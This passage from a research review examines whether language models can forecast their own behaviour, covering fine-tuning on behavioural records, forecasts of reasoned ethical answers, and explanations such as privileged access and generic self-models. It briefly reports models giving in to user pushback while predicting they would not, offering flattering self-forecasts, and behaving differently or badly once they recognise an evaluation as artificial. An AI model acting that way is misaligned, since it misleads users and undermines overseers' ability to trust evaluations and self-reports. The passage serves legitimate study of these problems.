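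Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain evaluations. Their forecasts of zero were correct, but the scores exclude these cases because there were no differences between conditions to predict. The study is therefore a better measure of whether models can tell where they are likely to misbehave than of whether a well-behaved model knows that it is well behaved.

### Training on the behavioural record

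If models lack information about their own tendencies, developers could train it in. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour. The target was each model's tendency to agree, measured by how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when the affirmative answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Models differ a good deal in this, so a general description of AI systems is little help. The figures below are for 40 held-out categories of question:

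| Model | Forecast and behaviour, before | Forecast and own new behaviour, after | Forecast and old behaviour, after | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training improved every model's forecasts of this tendency but also changed the tendency itself. The training examples recorded how each model behaved beforehand, so a model could learn an outdated description of itself. Blandfort and Pawar say this happened most with Llama, but their published figures, as labelled, show it for Qwen instead. Qwen's forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most, but its forecasts fit the new behaviour better. Researchers have to measure the behaviour again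 after training before they can say how well a model predicts it. They could then train the model on the new measurements and repeat until its forecasts matched its behaviour, as in the search for a self-consistent forecast.

Training can also make a model easier for others to predict. Llama's forecasts of its own demographic bias improved by 0.22, but predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. At most, the remaining 0.09 reflects learning about itself. The remainder for Gemma was 0.29. Predictions of exam accuracy and of giving in to pushback showed no consistent gain across models.

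The researchers also repeated the training that Binder and colleagues used. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between the models' predictions and their general tendencies barely changed, going from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen. Evidently a model can learn to predict its answer to a given prompt without learning how it tends to behave.

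Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason. While a model reads a prompt, its network is already computing the start of an answer, so training only has to connect that computation to the report. Lindsey's placed-word experiments also concerned this kind of internal state. How often a model does something across hundreds of situations isn't part of any one computation. The rate follows from the weights, but the network doesn't have to represent it. If it doesn't, training can only teach the model the rate as a fact to memorise. Researchers could test this hypothesis by looking for a model's own rates in its internal activity while it answers.

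### An immediate forecast of a reasoned conclusion

A language model that reasons in writing may reach a different conclusion from the one it would give at once. If it must forecast that conclusion without reasoning, one process has to predict another. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a test of this from ethical dilemmas with two options. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. Each model then faced a dilemma in three ways:

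- It reasoned step by step and gave a probability for each option. The average over ten attempts is p, the behaviour to predict.
- It gave probabilities immediately, without reasoning. Call these p*.
- It forecast, also immediately, the probabilities it would give after reasoning. Call these p′.

If a model used its present inclination as its forecast, the forecast p′ would equal the immediate answer p*. To see whether the model does better, Naphade and colleagues measured how far each was from its reasoned conclusion p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergences K(p ‖ p′) and K(p ‖ p*). GPT-5.2's forecast was much closer to its reasoned conclusion than its immediate answer was. They conclude that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour.

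On this measure, forecasts may beat immediate answers just by being more cautious, especially on dilemmas selected for being controversial. In an invented example, the reasoned answers average 0.6 for the first option and the immediate answer is 0.95, which gives the immediate answer a divergence of 0.56. A forecaster that gave every dilemma even odds would have a divergence of only 0.02, without any information about the model. Adding even odds as a baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from caution.

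The prompts also differ in that only the one asking for a forecast mentions detailed, step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to focus on its own biases. This may lead the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-32B, where the forecasting prompt spread attention more widely over the text in one late layer. Copying that attention pattern into the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the shift from immediate answer to forecast. The researchers conjecture that wider attention produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast is partly a better first answer. One test would be to ask the model what a capable AI system in general would conclude after reasoning.

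Over four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), which is one of the necessary comparisons. Besides the dilemmas, the tasks were predicting a particular word of one's next answer, recognising which version of a question had produced a text, and guessing a word from one's own clues. The published self-prediction score is 68.7% on the dilemmas, higher than nine of the ten models listed, but 39.1% on recognising the question, lower than eight of them. The advantage therefore seems to lie in forecasting, and the near-twin objection applies to it as it does to Llama's advantage.

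In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. When asked what its first word would be, the model gave those words, although it had never been trained on that question. This shows that ordinary training can produce correct self-predictions. But the model could succeed by simply responding to the original question. Binder and colleagues had avoided this shortcut by asking about properties of the response.

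### Weighing the explanations

If models had no privileged access of any kind, a second model trained on a first model's behaviour should predict the first as well as the first predicts itself, provided both are equally suited to the task. Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, but this is weak evidence of privileged access until someone repeats the test with a model very similar to Llama. The experiment in which a model's self-predictions changed along with its behaviour is harder to explain without such access, because the training contained no new information about self-prediction.

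A self-model learned from text about AI best explains the results of the nine evaluations. Such a self-model would describe other models about as well as it describes the model that has it, would do no worse when the question didn't mention the model itself, and would be flattering if the text was flattering. It can't explain how a trained model predicts the second character of its own answers, because no text about AI contains that information. Both kinds of result are compatible if models can access what they are about to answer but fall back on a general description when asked how they tend to behave.

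That account also requires the reporting and acting processes to differ, and Blandfort and Pawar have evidence that they do. Telling models exactly how a test worked didn't improve their forecasts, but showing them the test items did, presumably because reading an item engages some of the processing that acting on it would. The weak agreement between grammar reports and sentence probabilities also suggests a difference. It is still unclear whether the acting process contains information that the reporting process fails to use, or whether that information isn't there until the model acts. Answering that would require measurements inside the network.

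The test may also change the behaviour. Fine-tuning clearly does, but asking for a forecast in a separate conversation can't, because it doesn't change the weights or the later text. A model may still act differently because it recognises an evaluation. If it then behaves better than usual, the gap between its flattering forecasts and its ordinary behaviour is even larger than the measured gap. The measured gap could instead be too large if the model treats the scenario as a game in which bad behaviour is expected.

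### Language models as self-predictors

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a scenario as artificial and behaved badly anyway, depending on what kind of artificial scenario it thought it was in. According to an argument on LessWrong, this is how a predictor would behave. On this view, a language model has no separate goal to pursue. It works out which continuation best fits the situation, including what people expect of an AI in that situation, and produces it. The argument also holds that training a model to please its users forces it to model what they think of it, so it acquires a model of itself.

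The view defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up that glass" is an action for someone whose beliefs of this sort reliably move their hand. A goal is an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. An accurate predictor that acts in the world should then learn to anticipate its own actions, and acting and self-prediction would be a single process.

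If a model uses the same general picture of what AI systems do both to act and to describe itself, its self-description should be generic and its behaviour should match that description. But the two often differ. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject, but it did give in, so whatever belief controlled its answers wasn't the one it reported.

A defender of this view could reply that the relevant beliefs are the probabilities the network gives to the next word. These match its behaviour only because its words are drawn from them. In that sense every language model predicts itself perfectly, just as any behaviour is rational under Holtman's reward function, which rewards an agent for whatever it does. The view adds something new about behaviour only if it connects the next-word probabilities to a self-model that the system also uses elsewhere, such as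 when someone asks what it would do. Song and colleagues found only a weak connection of this kind for grammar, and larger models in the nine evaluations showed no clear sign of a stronger one.

The tests so far have also kept forecast and behaviour in separate conversations, so the forecast could not affect the behaviour. Researchers could ask half the models for a forecast in the same conversation, just before the situation arises, and compare their behaviour with that of models not asked. A model that forecast 0% and then held its ground more often would be acting on its forecast, as the LessWrong view predicts. Researchers would also have to try a forecast attributed to a different model, to check that the model treated the original forecast as its own.
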